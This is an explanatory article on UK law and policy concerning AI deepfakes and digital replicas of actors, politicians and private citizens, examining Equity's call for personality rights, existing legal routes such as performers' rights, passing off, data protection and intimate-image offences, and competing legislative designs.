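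Actresses have a second grievance that has little to do with lost fees. A fake sex scene can affect a woman's auditions and publicity interviews, and she may face it on top of the usual abuse directed at well-known people. Newer tools have made it possible to target anyone with a photograph online, including classmates, colleagues and former partners. For them, the harm is seldom commercial. Victims describe humiliation and fear, and some leave social media altogether.

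The evidence for this part of the letter is strong, although nobody knows how many victims there are. The signatories mention only "videos", which understates the problem because most of Grok's output in January was still images. UK criminal law now covers much of this conduct, so whether a new civil right would help is a separate question.

### Deepfakes of politicians

On 8 October 2023, as Labour's annual conference opened, an anonymous account on X posted a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, swearing at his staff. It reached about 1.5 million views. A month later, the London mayor, Sadiq Khan, was heard in fake audio dismissing the importance of Armistice weekend and favouring a pro-Palestinian march on the same day. Khan later said that the audio had nearly caused serious disorder.

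During the 2024 general election campaign, a doctored clip appeared to show Labour's Wes Streeting insulting a fellow politician, Diane Abbott. BBC reporters traced it to a small network of X accounts that had been creating such clips and posting comments to make them look genuine. In October 2025, a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he had defected to Reform UK, and Freeman reported it to the police.

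These cases are real and unpleasant, but there are few of them. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, identified only 16 viral AI fakes or pieces of AI disinformation during the 2024 campaign and found no evidence that they had affected the result. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats, so a few clips could hardly have decided the election. A by-election with a margin of a few hundred votes would be more vulnerable, especially if a convincing fake appeared the night before.

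Experiments on deepfakes mostly find modest effects. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested invented scandals about a politician on more than 5,000 Americans. The deepfake video was no more persuasive than the same story as text or audio, which suggests that people do not need AI to spread a lie. *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber and colleagues, 2021) tested a fake clip of a Dutch party leader on 278 people. Participants thought worse of the leader afterwards, but not of the party.

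The effect of deepfakes on trust may matter more than their effect on votes. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in the UK. The video left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media.

Those experiments used deepfakes from before the current generation of models and measured reactions straight after a single viewing, so they cannot rule out a larger effect from better fakes seen repeatedly over months. The scam-call study gives some support to the worry about trust, because listeners often mistook real human voices for AI. If voters do the same, a politician recorded saying something disgraceful can claim that the recording is fake.

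There is good evidence for the claim that people make deepfakes "designed to harm our democracy", but only weak evidence that these have measurably damaged a British election. The clearest victims so far are the politicians depicted. Some women politicians are also targeted with sexual deepfakes. Channel 4 News reported in July 2024 that fake pornographic pictures of several senior British women politicians had been online for years.

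## What protection does UK law already give against a digital replica?

The letter's statement that "there are no protections in place" is wrong as it stands. In England and Wales it is a crime to make or share a fake sexual image of an adult without consent. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report, and a celebrity can sue an advertiser who fakes an endorsement. These laws cover sexual images and misled customers, but no UK law covers imitation itself. The person imitated therefore has no legal recourse against many replicas. Working performers who are not famous are among the least protected.

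### No general right in one's own image

English law has no general personality right, so people have to rely on what the government and the law firm RWK Goodman (2025) have both called a "patchwork" of other laws. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, lists data protection, online safety regulation, criminal offences, civil claims such as defamation, and intellectual property rights such as trade marks.

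This arrangement dates from a time when convincing impersonations of actors were rare because they required an impressionist or an effects department, and the victims were mostly public figures. Eight months before the letter, the government accepted that ordinary people are now frequent targets and that existing protections do not give most individuals "meaningful control of their image or voice". That admission supports the signatories' case better than their own sentence does.

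Anyone who objects to a replica must find a claim whose conditions happen to fit the case. Copyright, performers' rights and data protection law apply across the UK. Much of the rest is the law of England and Wales, and the law in Scotland and Northern Ireland differs in places.

### Performances and recordings

Performers' rights seem the most obvious protection for an actor. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, others need a performer's consent to record a live performance, copy the recording or distribute copies. The rights cover acting, dance, music, variety acts and reading a literary work aloud. They last for at least 50 years, and up to 70 years from release for a sound recording.

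These rights cover only the recording of a performance, not the way someone performs, so human impressionists have always been free to imitate other performers. A company needs permission to copy and sell a recording of Judi Dench reading a sonnet. If it generates a reading of a different sonnet in her voice, the result contains no recording of anything she did. The UK Government thinks a performer would be unlikely to succeed in a claim against this kind of AI-generated performance.

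Making a replica may still infringe the performer's rights, because somebody usually has to copy a recording into the software. This resembles the dispute over training AI on copyright works. But the law applies only to copying the whole or a "substantial part" of a performance, and a court might not regard three seconds of an audiobook as substantial, even though that is enough for some cloning models. The performer must also still hold the right, and the government heard anecdotal evidence that performers often transfer theirs to a producer or director.

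Performers also have moral rights, which they can waive but not sell. These let them insist on a credit and object to distortions of a performance that damage their reputation. An audiobook narrator might have a claim if someone used AI to change the words in an existing recording, but a replica generated from scratch does not distort any earlier performance.

Actors usually don't own the copyright in the portraits, recordings and films used to make a replica of them. Copyright in a sound recording first belongs to its producer, and copyright in a film first belongs to its producer and principal director. A replica infringes copyright only if it reproduces a substantial part of one of these works. If someone swaps an actor's face into a pornographic film, for example, the company that made the film may have the clearest copyright claim. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says an exception for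 parody may protect deepfakes made to mock someone.

When the letter came out, John Enser, a copyright and media lawyer at the firm CMS, said performers had "no direct protections" against replicas and that only a new law could change this, according to Inquisitr. He also said that someone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but that a third party such as a film studio might hold those rights.

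These statements are consistent and together describe the position better than the letter does. "Probably" seems fair for a clone made in Britain from long stretches of commercial recordings. It is less convincing if the maker used a very short clip or did the copying abroad, since UK copyright covers acts in the UK. Even if a studio has a good claim, the actor cannot make it sue, and the studio might lose nothing from the deepfake or want to make replicas of its own.

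Registering a trade mark helps only slightly. A person can in theory register a clip of their voice, but the clip must distinguish one business's goods or services from another's, and the protection depends on the words in it. Registering a spoken catchphrase would do little to stop a voice clone from reading out an insurance advertisement. The owner must also show that the other party used the mark in the course of trade.

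### False endorsement

Celebrities have a better chance with passing off, a civil claim against someone who misleads the public into thinking that a person or business supplies or endorses a product. The claimant must prove goodwill or a reputation in business, a misrepresentation likely to mislead customers, and resulting damage.

The racing driver Eddie Irvine sued the radio station Talksport, then called Talk Radio, for passing off after it altered a photograph of him in 1999. For a promotional leaflet, the station replaced the mobile phone in his hand with a radio marked with its name. The High Court decided in 2002 that a false endorsement could be passing off. It found that Irvine had a significant reputation and that a good part of the audience would have believed he had recommended the station. The following year the Court of Appeal raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least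 he would have charged for a real endorsement.

*Irvine v Talksport* is a useful precedent because the picture of Irvine was doctored, and a court would have little reason to treat an AI-generated picture more leniently. Damages are limited, however. Irvine received a commercial fee, so an actor who normally earns a few hundred pounds for a voiceover should expect far less.

Rihanna won a similar case over an ordinary photograph. In 2012 the fashion chain Topshop sold a T-shirt with her picture on it. The photographer had licensed the picture to Topshop, so she had no copyright claim. In *Fenty v Arcadia* (Fenty is Rihanna's surname, and Arcadia owned Topshop), the High Court ruled for her in 2013 and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2015. Fans were likely to think she had approved the shirt, because Topshop had publicised its links with her and the picture resembled publicity for one of her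 albums. Both courts stressed that she had no general right to control her image, and one appeal judge thought the case was close to the borderline.

According to the government's report, no court has yet applied passing off to an unauthorised digital replica. A well-known actor would have a good chance against an advertiser who used a convincing replica to suggest an endorsement, but a lesser-known performer would struggle to prove enough reputation. A song or video labelled as AI-generated might not mislead anyone, so the label could defeat the claim even though the performer never consented and the product still benefits from the resemblance.

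### Personal data, privacy and reputation

Data protection law is open to far more people, because a claimant needs neither fame nor ownership of a recording. A recognisable replica can count as personal data, just as the original recording can. An organisation that uses either needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not outweigh. The person can object, ask the organisation to erase the data, complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), or sue for compensation, including for distress.

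Lewis Silkin suggested erasure as a possible route for performers in 2023, but it has limits. A company can delete the original recording but keep a voice model built from it, and argue that the model is no longer personal data. It also cannot delete copies that strangers have downloaded. There are also exemptions for journalism, art, and purely personal or household use. The special protection for biometric data probably does not help either, because it applies when an organisation uses the data to identify someone, and a cloning company uses it to imitate them.

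Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times* concludes that these rules give no clear basis for preventing someone from creating a replica or using it commercially. Enforcement is weak too. BECS told the government that the ICO needed adequate resources to act on breaches, and Gayanne Potter's complaint about the ScotRail voice failed on jurisdiction.

Misuse of private information covers less. The claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which the court then weighs against freedom of expression. The model Naomi Campbell won the leading case in 2004, over newspaper photographs of her leaving a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. A fake can sometimes qualify, because the courts have held that a defendant cannot defeat a claim simply by showing that the private information is false. A fabricated video of someone in a hospital bed might therefore support a claim, though one of the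 same person selling shampoo probably would not.

Whether a replica is defamatory depends on what it appears to show. The claimant must prove that it lowered their reputation and caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to it. They normally have one year to sue. The golfer Cyril Tolley won a defamation case over a chocolate advertisement that featured a caricature of him. Tolley was an amateur, and in 1931 the House of Lords accepted that readers might think he had been paid for it. Most actors do paid work, so few could argue that an ordinary advertisement harms their reputation in the same way.

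In 1995 two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours*, Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, lost a defamation case that is a much closer parallel to deepfakes. The *News of the World* had printed pictures of them in pornographic poses, which the makers of a computer game had created by putting the actors' faces on other people's bodies. The newspaper's article explained this. The House of Lords rejected the claim because a reasonable reader would read the article as well as look at the pictures, and would know that the actors had not posed. Labelling a deepfake clearly can defeat a defamation claim in the same way, however humiliating the picture is.

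Mishcon de Reya's *When AI impersonates* (2025) lists malicious falsehood among the possible claims. It requires a false statement, made maliciously, that causes or is likely to cause financial loss. Gorden Kaye, star of the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*, relied on it in 1990 after a newspaper's journalists entered his hospital room, photographed him and presented the result as an interview. The Court of Appeal could not give him a remedy for the invasion of privacy, but it stopped the newspaper from claiming that he had consented, because that claim threatened his ability to sell his story. An actor could make a similar argument about a replica that implies consent, if viewers recognise the actor and the false impression threatens the actor's income.

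### Advertising rules

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded regulator, enforces codes that apply to both real and synthetic people. On television and radio, with limited exceptions, advertisers may not feature a living person without permission. The code for online and print advertising only urges advertisers to get written permission before implying that somebody approves of a product, but it requires them to hold evidence that an endorsement is genuine.

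Complaining to the ASA is free and does not require a lawyer. The ASA can tell the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement and ask media owners to stop carrying it, but it cannot fine the advertiser or award compensation. Consumer law also bans misleading commercial practices, and the Competition and Markets Authority can impose heavy fines for them. Those fines are meant to protect customers, and a cloned performer cannot claim a share.

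### Fake intimate images

The letter's "no protections" claim is least accurate for sexual images. Since 31 January 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate photograph or film of someone without their consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that they consent. The offence, which the Online Safety Act 2023 added to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, covers deepfakes because it applies to an image that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The basic offence does not require a bad motive. Sharing the image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, is a more serious offence, and threatening to share one is also a crime.

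Making such an image became a separate offence two years later. Parliament created the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, but it did not take effect until 6 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok. The wave of Grok images at the turn of the year therefore predates the new offence, although the offence of sharing such images was already in force.

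The 2025 Act covers a "purported intimate image". According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, this must look like a photograph or film of the person, appear to be of an adult and appear to show them in an intimate state. Asking someone else to make one is also an offence, even if no image results and wherever in the world the other person is. Prosecutors must bring a case within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. The law on images of children is older and stricter, and it already covered fake indecent photographs.

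These offences leave some gaps. "Intimate" includes nudity, underwear and sexual acts, but may not include a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, which many Grok users asked for. A sexually explicit voice clone with no picture is not covered because it is not an image. The online safety charity SWGfL notes that the offence of making or requesting an image covers only England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland were still considering similar laws when it wrote.

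Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made it an offence in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for generating purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A company can commit the offence, and so can a director who consents to it. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use.

The law clearly covers an app advertised as a way to digitally undress classmates. Its application to a general image generator that some customers misuse is less clear, and the developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. Parliament also gave courts the power to order offenders to delete images, but the government had not brought that power into force by August 2026.

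Other crimes can cover non-sexual replicas. Using a cloned voice to trick someone out of money is fraud. Repeated fakes aimed at one person can amount to harassment. Since January 2024 it has also been an offence to send a knowingly false message, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. A person who makes a fake as a joke, or to earn advertising revenue, may lack that intention.

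### What platforms must do

Under the Online Safety Act, social media companies must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take it down when they become aware of it. They have stronger duties for priority offences, which include sharing intimate images. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the rules.

The 48-hour limit for removing intimate images took effect on 29 June 2026. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the 48 hours start when the platform receives a report from the person in the image or someone acting for them. The report must include contact details and enough information to find the image. The platform must also have systems to take down copies that are identical or substantially the same. Search engines have a matching duty to stop people finding the image. A provider can refuse if it considers that the image is not intimate, or that the person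 reporting it has no connection with the subject.

A platform that fails to act could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or have its service blocked in the UK, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Osborne Clarke (2026) also mentions personal criminal liability. The new offence is failing, without reasonable excuse, to comply with a requirement about intimate images that Ofcom has already imposed in a formal decision, so an executive does not become criminally liable just because the platform misses the 48-hour deadline.

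The Online Safety Act does not cover some AI chatbots because users do not share content with one another on them. The Technology Secretary can now extend the Act to these chatbots by regulation, according to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The power concerns illegal content, so it would not create a general rule against imitating people.

The same limit applies to all the platform duties. "Illegal content" means content that amounts to certain criminal offences. A replica that gives someone a civil claim for passing off does not count, and no 48-hour deadline applies to it. A platform that knows it is hosting unlawful material may lose its protection from being sued, which gives it a reason to respond to complaints. But Warner Music Group and Sony Music told the government that streaming services had received several thousand unauthorised voice clones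 of their artists, and that takedown notices had mixed success. An individual actor has far less influence over a platform than a major record label.

### An audiobook narrator in a foreign advertisement

Suppose an actor records a ten-hour audiobook for a British publisher and transfers her rights in the recording. She is known in the audiobook business but not to the general public. A company based abroad copies thirty seconds of the recording, clones her voice and uses the clone in an online mattress advertisement aimed at customers in Britain. The advertisement does not name her, but a friend recognises the voice and tells her.

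Her reading of the novel was a protected performance, but the advertisement contains a new script and no part of the recording. A claim over the thirty seconds that the company copied would also be difficult, because she has transferred that right, the company probably made the copy abroad, and it can argue that thirty seconds out of ten hours is not a substantial part. The publisher faces some of the same problems over copyright, although it may have a claim under the law of the country where the copying took place. It may not sue, because the advertisement has not reduced its audiobook sales. Enser's point applies here, because someone's rights may well have been infringed, but not the actor's.

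A passing off claim also looks weak. Most listeners do not recognise her voice, so they do not think that anyone in particular has endorsed the mattress. She could argue more promisingly that casting directors know her voice and would assume she had done the job, but nobody has tested that argument on a digital replica. The claim would be much stronger if the advertisement used Stephen Fry's voice.

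Her best legal argument may be data protection. The company used a recording of an identifiable person without asking her, for a purpose she could not have expected. UK law can apply to a foreign company that offers goods to people in Britain, though the company may dispute that the law covers this use of her data. She could demand erasure and claim compensation for distress. If the company ignores her, the ICO may be unable or unwilling to pursue it.

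The other civil claims offer her little protection. She has sold recordings of her voice to the public, so its sound is not private. An advertisement for mattresses does not damage her reputation, though one for a fraudulent investment might if people recognised her. For malicious falsehood, she would have to prove that the false impression was likely to cost her money. The criminal law on intimate images does not apply, and fraud would be relevant only if the company was cheating its customers.

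Even a good claim might not be worth pursuing. The actor would have to serve court papers on a company abroad and then enforce the judgment there. A 2019 Hague treaty that helps enforce British judgments abroad excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property cases. Damages based on an ordinary voiceover fee could easily be less than the cost of a lawyer.

In practice she would probably start by complaining to the ASA and to the platform carrying the advertisement. If the advertiser is foreign, the ASA may refer the complaint to the regulator in that country, or take what action it can if there is no suitable regulator. The platform may remove the advertisement under its own rules on impersonation. She could get the advertisement taken down and still receive no payment.

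### A private citizen in a fake video

Suppose someone makes a fake video of a schoolteacher shouting racist abuse at a pupil and posts it anonymously to a local social media group. The teacher has never performed professionally, and the video contains nothing sexual.

Performers' rights and passing off do not help the teacher, because there is no earlier performance and she has no business goodwill. Copyright could help if the maker animated a selfie, because she probably owns the copyright in the photograph and could complain that the video reproduces it. An actor whose studio portrait was animated would usually have to rely on the photographer to complain. The teacher would be in the same position if the maker used a school photograph.

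Defamation suits her case much better than the narrator's. People who believe the video will think she abused a child, and she could lose her job. She would have to sue within a year and find out who posted the video, which may mean asking a court to order the platform to disclose the information it holds. Legal aid is not normally available for defamation, so she may be unable to afford to sue even if her case is strong.

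She could also use data protection law against the maker, since the household exemption is unlikely to cover a video posted to a large group. If the maker intended to cause her serious distress, the police could consider the false communications offence, and further videos might amount to harassment. Once the platform became aware of a video that amounted to one of these crimes, it would have to remove it. But the moderator would find it difficult to judge a stranger's intention from a short clip, and has no 48-hour deadline.

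Her legal position is weaker if the video is less extreme. Suppose it shows her singing badly in a supermarket, with a small "AI" label, and pupils share it for weeks, so she dreads going to work. A defamation claim would probably fail because nobody thinks less of her character, and a single joke is unlikely to be a crime. She might still persuade a court that the use of her image was unfair under data protection law, but she has no right simply to refuse that use. In its report, the government acknowledges that imitations can harm people's dignity without meeting "the bar for criminal, civil or regulatory action".

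### Routes, coverage and gaps

| Route | What it covers | Who can use it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performers' rights | Copying or distributing a recorded performance | The performer, or whoever now holds the rights | A new performance in the same voice or likeness |
| Copyright | Copying a substantial part of a film, recording or photograph | The copyright owner, often a studio or photographer | A face or voice as such |
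| Trade marks | Commercial use of a registered name, image or sound | The owner of the mark | New words in a similar voice |
| Passing off | False endorsement that misleads customers | Someone with goodwill or reputation | Unknown performers; possibly labelled replicas |
| Data protection | Unfair or unlawful use of personal data | Any identifiable living person | Exemptions, foreign companies and weak enforcement |
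| Misuse of private information | Private matters, sometimes including false ones | Someone with a reasonable expectation of privacy | Public or commercial uses of a likeness |
| Defamation | Serious harm to reputation | The person defamed | Flattering, harmless or clearly labelled fakes |
| Malicious falsehood | Malicious false statements that threaten income | The person whose income is at risk | Proving malice and likely loss |
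| Advertising rules | Unauthorised portrayals and false endorsements in advertisements | Anyone can complain | No compensation |
| Intimate image offences | Making, requesting or sharing fake intimate images | Police and prosecutors | Non-sexual replicas and audio; the law varies across the UK |
| Platform duties | Illegal content, with a 48-hour limit for intimate images | Users report; Ofcom enforces | Replicas that are not criminal |

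## What would the personality rights Equity wants actually do?

The rights Equity wants would let people object to imitation itself. The audiobook narrator whose cloned voice is used to sell mattresses would need to prove only that the voice was a replica of hers and that she had not agreed to it, without having to show that the company had copied a protected recording or misled its customers. That would fill the largest gap in current law. But Equity has set out only an outline, not a draft statute, and the right could be strong or nearly useless depending on choices the union has not made in public.

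### A right to license and a right to object

According to Inquisitr's report on Equity's announcement of the letter, the plan has two parts. Professional performers would have a property right that would let them license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. Everyone, performers included, could object to unauthorised digital replicas and to false attribution. In the letter itself, on Megaphone UK, the signatories ask only for "rights" over personality.

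This summary is brief and second-hand, but it fits Equity's earlier requests. The union's response to the government's copyright consultation called for new image rights and updated performers' rights and moral rights, according to the UK Government. Delegates at its 2025 conference voted to seek rights that would help artists protect and license their likeness. Feyesa Wakjira, the actor who proposed the motion, said that consent must be informed and pay fair, Morning Star reported. Both requests were mainly for performers and other artists, and the call for a right covering everyone else seems to have become prominent later.

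An actor might license her voice to a games company for one game over two years. If the company reused it in a sequel, she could already sue for breach of contract. The property right would matter more if the company sold the voice file to another business. That business would have no contract with her, but it would infringe her right by using the voice.

False attribution means presenting someone as responsible for work they did not do. The 1988 copyright Act gives authors and film directors a right against it, but the equivalent rights for performers do not include one. False attribution and unauthorised replicas overlap only partly. A record company that releases an unauthorised AI copy of a singer's voice, clearly labelled as AI, has not falsely attributed anything to her. If it hires a human soundalike and puts the singer's name on the cover, it has falsely attributed the recording to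 her without making a replica.

Parliament would also have to decide who counts as a professional performer. Footballers, models and newsreaders earn money from their appearance or voice too, and existing performers' rights do not cover sport. The definition may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can object to a replica can also charge for agreeing to one. But without a property right, a footballer could sell only a promise not to object, and the company that paid for it could not use it to stop a rival from making its own replica.

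### Property and personal rights

Owners can license a property right, sell it, leave it to their children or lose it to creditors, while a personal right stays with one person, who cannot sell it. UK performers already have both kinds of right. They can sell the right to control copies of their recordings, but they can only waive their moral rights, which means promising not to enforce them.

The difference affects whether performers can withdraw consent. A licence normally binds the performer until it ends, whereas data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time. A right based purely on continuing consent would suit cinema badly, because producers would be reluctant to spend £50 million on a film if the star could withdraw permission to use her likeness after shooting.

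Someone whose property right has been infringed can also ask for at least the fee they would have charged. A schoolteacher has no usual fee, so her claim would be mainly about distress and getting the video removed. Macfarlanes points out that the American right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity, does not require proof that customers were confused. A similar right would help performers who are not famous enough to sue for passing off.

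The hardest question is whether performers could assign the right, meaning sell it outright. The UK Government reported that some performers in the consultation wanted control that could not be assigned, while organisations representing them commercially often wanted control that could. A record label that owned a singer's right could sue people who cloned her voice, and she might welcome its legal help. But it could also license replicas she hated, or refuse to let her make one herself.

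The owner of a transferable right can sign it away or have it taken. When the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, campaigned for such a right in New York, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy warned that people could "lose ownership over our own identities".

Inquisitr's summary of Equity's plan mentions licences but not outright sale, though the union does not appear to have asked for a ban on such sales. Having two rights would offer some protection, because a performer who had sold the commercial right could still use the personal one to object to, say, a fake sex scene. She would lose this protection if producers could make her waive the personal right in the same contract.

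### Three British designs

Two other British proposals from 2026 show what Equity has left open. In *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (2026), Hayleigh Bosher, an academic at Brunel University of London, proposes amending the 1988 Act to give everyone a right that would arise without registration.

The Labour MP Chi Onwurah announced the second proposal in September as a Ten Minute Rule Bill, a procedure backbenchers use mainly to publicise an idea. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she is mainly concerned with technology companies that build models of their users to predict their behaviour, but she also wants the definition to cover deepfakes.

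| Choice | Equity | Bosher | Onwurah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the right covers | Voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness | Voice, image, name and likeness | Simulated appearance or thinking, including speech and behaviour |
| Is making a replica enough? | Apparently yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does malice matter? | Unclear | No | No |
| How people give permission | Licences for agreed uses and periods | The right cannot be waived, and the law can require payment for a transfer | Explicit consent, as in data protection law |
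| After death | Continues, but not necessarily for ever | 70 years | Possible exemption for the dead |
| Who is liable | Not stated | Makers, sharers, toolmakers and platforms | Not stated |

### How close an imitation must be

None of the three proposals has a precise test of resemblance. One option is to ask whether the copy is "visibly or audibly recognisable to others", which is how *AI human avatars* (2025), a briefing on digital cloning, describes an avatar.

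Much would depend on who has to recognise the person. The narrator's friend recognised her in the mattress advertisement, but most listeners would not have. If the general public had to recognise the person, the right would not protect the working performers whom passing off already leaves unprotected. Requiring only recognition by someone who knows the person would be fairer to those performers, but it would also cover many coincidental resemblances, because people sometimes mistake one real voice for another, as Tang and Groh found.

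A court would therefore want to know what the company did as well as how the result sounds, including whether it uploaded the narrator's audiobook or typed her name into the software. The company would hold that evidence, so the statute would need to make it disclose its records, or require it to prove that it had not copied the narrator once she had shown a close resemblance. Equity has not said publicly which it prefers.

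Parliament could put mannerisms into a statute. Equity's 2022 campaign looked to Guernsey's image right as a model, according to *Actors Act Against AI*, and Guernsey's law lists mannerisms. Proving that a mannerism belongs to someone is harder. Plenty of people raise one eyebrow or walk with a slight stoop, and nobody should own either habit. A sensible law would count mannerisms only as part of an overall impression that identifies a particular person.

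That would still leave out some of the people Equity represents. Suppose a studio records a dancer's movements and uses them to animate a dragon. Viewers couldn't recognise the dancer, even though the studio has copied her work precisely. Stronger performers' rights over motion-capture data would protect her better than a right based on recognition, which may be one reason Equity asked the government for both.

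The more the right covers mannerisms, the closer it comes to protecting style. Photographers and other visual artists complained in the consultation about AI tools that imitate their work on request. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee examined AI works made "in the style of" creators. Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026) explains that the committee recommended new statutory protections against unauthorised replicas, though Wiggin notes that the committee stopped short of explicitly calling for personality rights. Extending Equity's right to style would be a mistake, because people can usually tell whether a video is supposed to show Brian Cox, but any actor who plays a gruff patriarch on television will have something in common with his performance in *Succession*.

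### Making, publishing and malice

The letter's signatories want to stop malicious replicas "being made". This makes sense for fake sexual images, which are already a crime to make in England and Wales, but it is harder to justify for everything else. A teenager who generates a clip of his favourite actor wishing his sister a happy birthday has made a replica without consent, and the actor will probably never know. A law against that would be very hard to enforce without intruding on people's private lives.

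But professional performers have good reason to care about unpublished replicas, because the proposed agreement with Pact does not require studios to delete their scans when a film is finished. If keeping a replica without permission were unlawful, an actor could demand deletion when the licence ended. Parliament could cover both situations fairly by applying the right to businesses that make or keep replicas and to anyone who publishes one.

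The letter also has a more serious problem, which is that it does not make clear whether a replica must be malicious for the right to apply. Bosher argues that the law should depend on the victim's consent because a perpetrator's intent can vary and is difficult to prove. She is right about the commercial cases. The mattress company means the narrator no harm and just wants a cheap advertisement, so a malice test would give her no more protection than she has now.

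Without a malice test, however, the law would treat an affectionate tribute and a vicious fake alike unless an exception applied. The wording of the exceptions would therefore matter a great deal.

### After death

Bosher reports that Equity wants the right to continue after the person's death, but not necessarily for ever. She proposes that it last for 70 years after death, the same as copyright in a novel. She reasons that a personality bears its owner's personal touch, as an original work does.

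The comparison with copyright is weak, because copyright is supposed to encourage people to create things, and a person's likeness exists without encouragement. Authors Alliance, a US group that represents writers, thinks that copying copyright's term for a replica right "makes little sense". The UK's existing right against false attribution lasts for 20 years after death. That shorter term would fit better, since it would cover most of the time when a replica is likely to hurt close family.

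Ending the right at death would be too harsh. Stevens & Bolton mentions that film-makers have already digitally reconstructed Carrie Fisher for *Star Wars*, and a family should have some say before a company puts a dead relative in an advertisement. Living actors also have an interest in the right lasting beyond death, because famous dead actors whom companies could use for free would be hard to compete with.

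### Remedies and who would pay

Equity has not published a list of remedies. If Parliament added the right to the 1988 Act, performers could probably use the Act's existing remedies, including damages and court orders to stop an infringement. Those would be enough for a star, but the narrator's legal costs could still exceed her damages, so a fixed minimum award or a cheap tribunal would help her more.

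In May 2026 Fleming told Equity's conference that he was "very confident" the government was serious about a personality rights framework, according to Morning Star's *Tax reliefs for AI companies with union agreements ‘potentially transformative’* (2026). He also said that individuals can enforce data protection law over their likeness or voice, but that unions are not in the same position. A right that Equity could enforce for hundreds of members at once would worry companies much more than one that each member had to enforce alone.

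Liability could fall on the person who asks for a replica, the company whose tool makes it or the platform that carries it. The UK Government reported that some respondents to the consultation wanted users, not AI developers, to be liable. Bosher would make all three liable, along with people who merely possess an unauthorised deepfake. She also reports Google's objection that developers might stop designing creative tools if the law could treat them as co-creators of what customers make.

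She replies that developers must ensure their applications do no harm, and gives the example of apps that undress people in photographs. Nobody needs such an app, but millions of people use general video generators for other things, so her example does not settle what should happen to those. A fairer rule would make a toolmaker liable if it advertised the ability to copy real people without their consent, or ignored repeated complaints about copies of a particular person. Platforms could be required to remove a replica after a valid notice, as they already are for intimate images.

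The choice matters because users are often anonymous or have no money. A right against users alone would be cheap for technology companies and of little use to most victims.

### Satire, biography and news

The most serious objection, from film companies and journalists, is that a personality right could suppress legitimate speech. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, told the government that even a narrow law "risks inadvertently chilling the fundamental right to freedom of expression". Google and Anthropic have raised similar worries. Pact also opposed new legislation and preferred transparency about AI training. In evidence to MPs, it had worried that a law might be "rushed", according to Broadcast's *Calls for more regional support also fed into CMS committee*.

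Studios and producers have a financial interest, since they would have to pay for some of the replicas a new right covered, but their argument is still good. A film about a living politician would be worthless if the politician could veto it, and researchers Bosher cites warn against restricting biographical films that need a replica of a real person. Bosher would allow exceptions for criticism, review, quotation and news reporting, and possibly for satire and parody along the lines of a Danish bill. INTA's *Legislation on Deep Fakes Digital Replicas* (2025), a resolution by an international association of trade mark owners, also supports protecting satire, parody, scholarship and honest news coverage.

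A law that covered only digital replicas would not affect human impressionists. But Bosher deliberately avoids tying the law to one technology, and under her broader right in a person's voice and image, an impressionist would have to rely on an exception. Some Equity members do impressions for a living, so it would be odd if the union's campaign led to a law that required them to ask permission.

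Suppose a comedy programme uses AI to show a government minister singing about a broken promise. The minister has not consented and may well consider the sketch malicious. The letter's signatories want politicians to have the same rights as everyone else, so on their wording alone the minister might have a claim. If the law had an exception for satire, the programme could broadcast the sketch without the minister's consent.

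The case is harder if somebody cuts out ten seconds the next day in which the fake minister announces a tax rise, and posts them without the song or the laughter, so that viewers take the clip for news. The exception should not protect the person who posted it, but the comedians should not become liable because a stranger misused their work. A good statute would consider how each person presented the replica, and would not protect every later use of a file because it began as a joke.

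Journalists worry about genuine pictures too. The Freelance's *So what is a ‘personality right’ and how could it go wrong?*, written for the newsletter of a London journalists' union branch, gives the hypothetical example of a politician using the right to suppress a photograph taken outside a crack den at three in the morning. The simplest solution is to define a replica as something in which the person did not really appear. The law would then not cover genuine photographs and recordings, so they would need no exception.

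Even so, a rich politician could claim in bad faith that the photograph was AI-generated and leave the newspaper to pay for proving otherwise. The Freelance therefore calls for stronger measures against lawsuits intended to silence critics. Parliament could also let courts throw out weak claims early. These safeguards would make the right slightly harder for honest claimants to use, but that seems a reasonable trade-off.

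### Signing the right away

The Freelance also recalls *The Congress*, a 2013 film in which Robin Wright plays a version of herself. A studio offers to scan her and take over all rights in her image, and if she refuses, she will never work again.

Most British actors would face that choice as a clause about replicas in a standard contract, and few could afford to turn down a part over it. Equity told the government that companies were also using contracts negotiated before the AI era to justify new uses. A transferable right could make this worse by giving producers a more clearly defined right to demand from actors.

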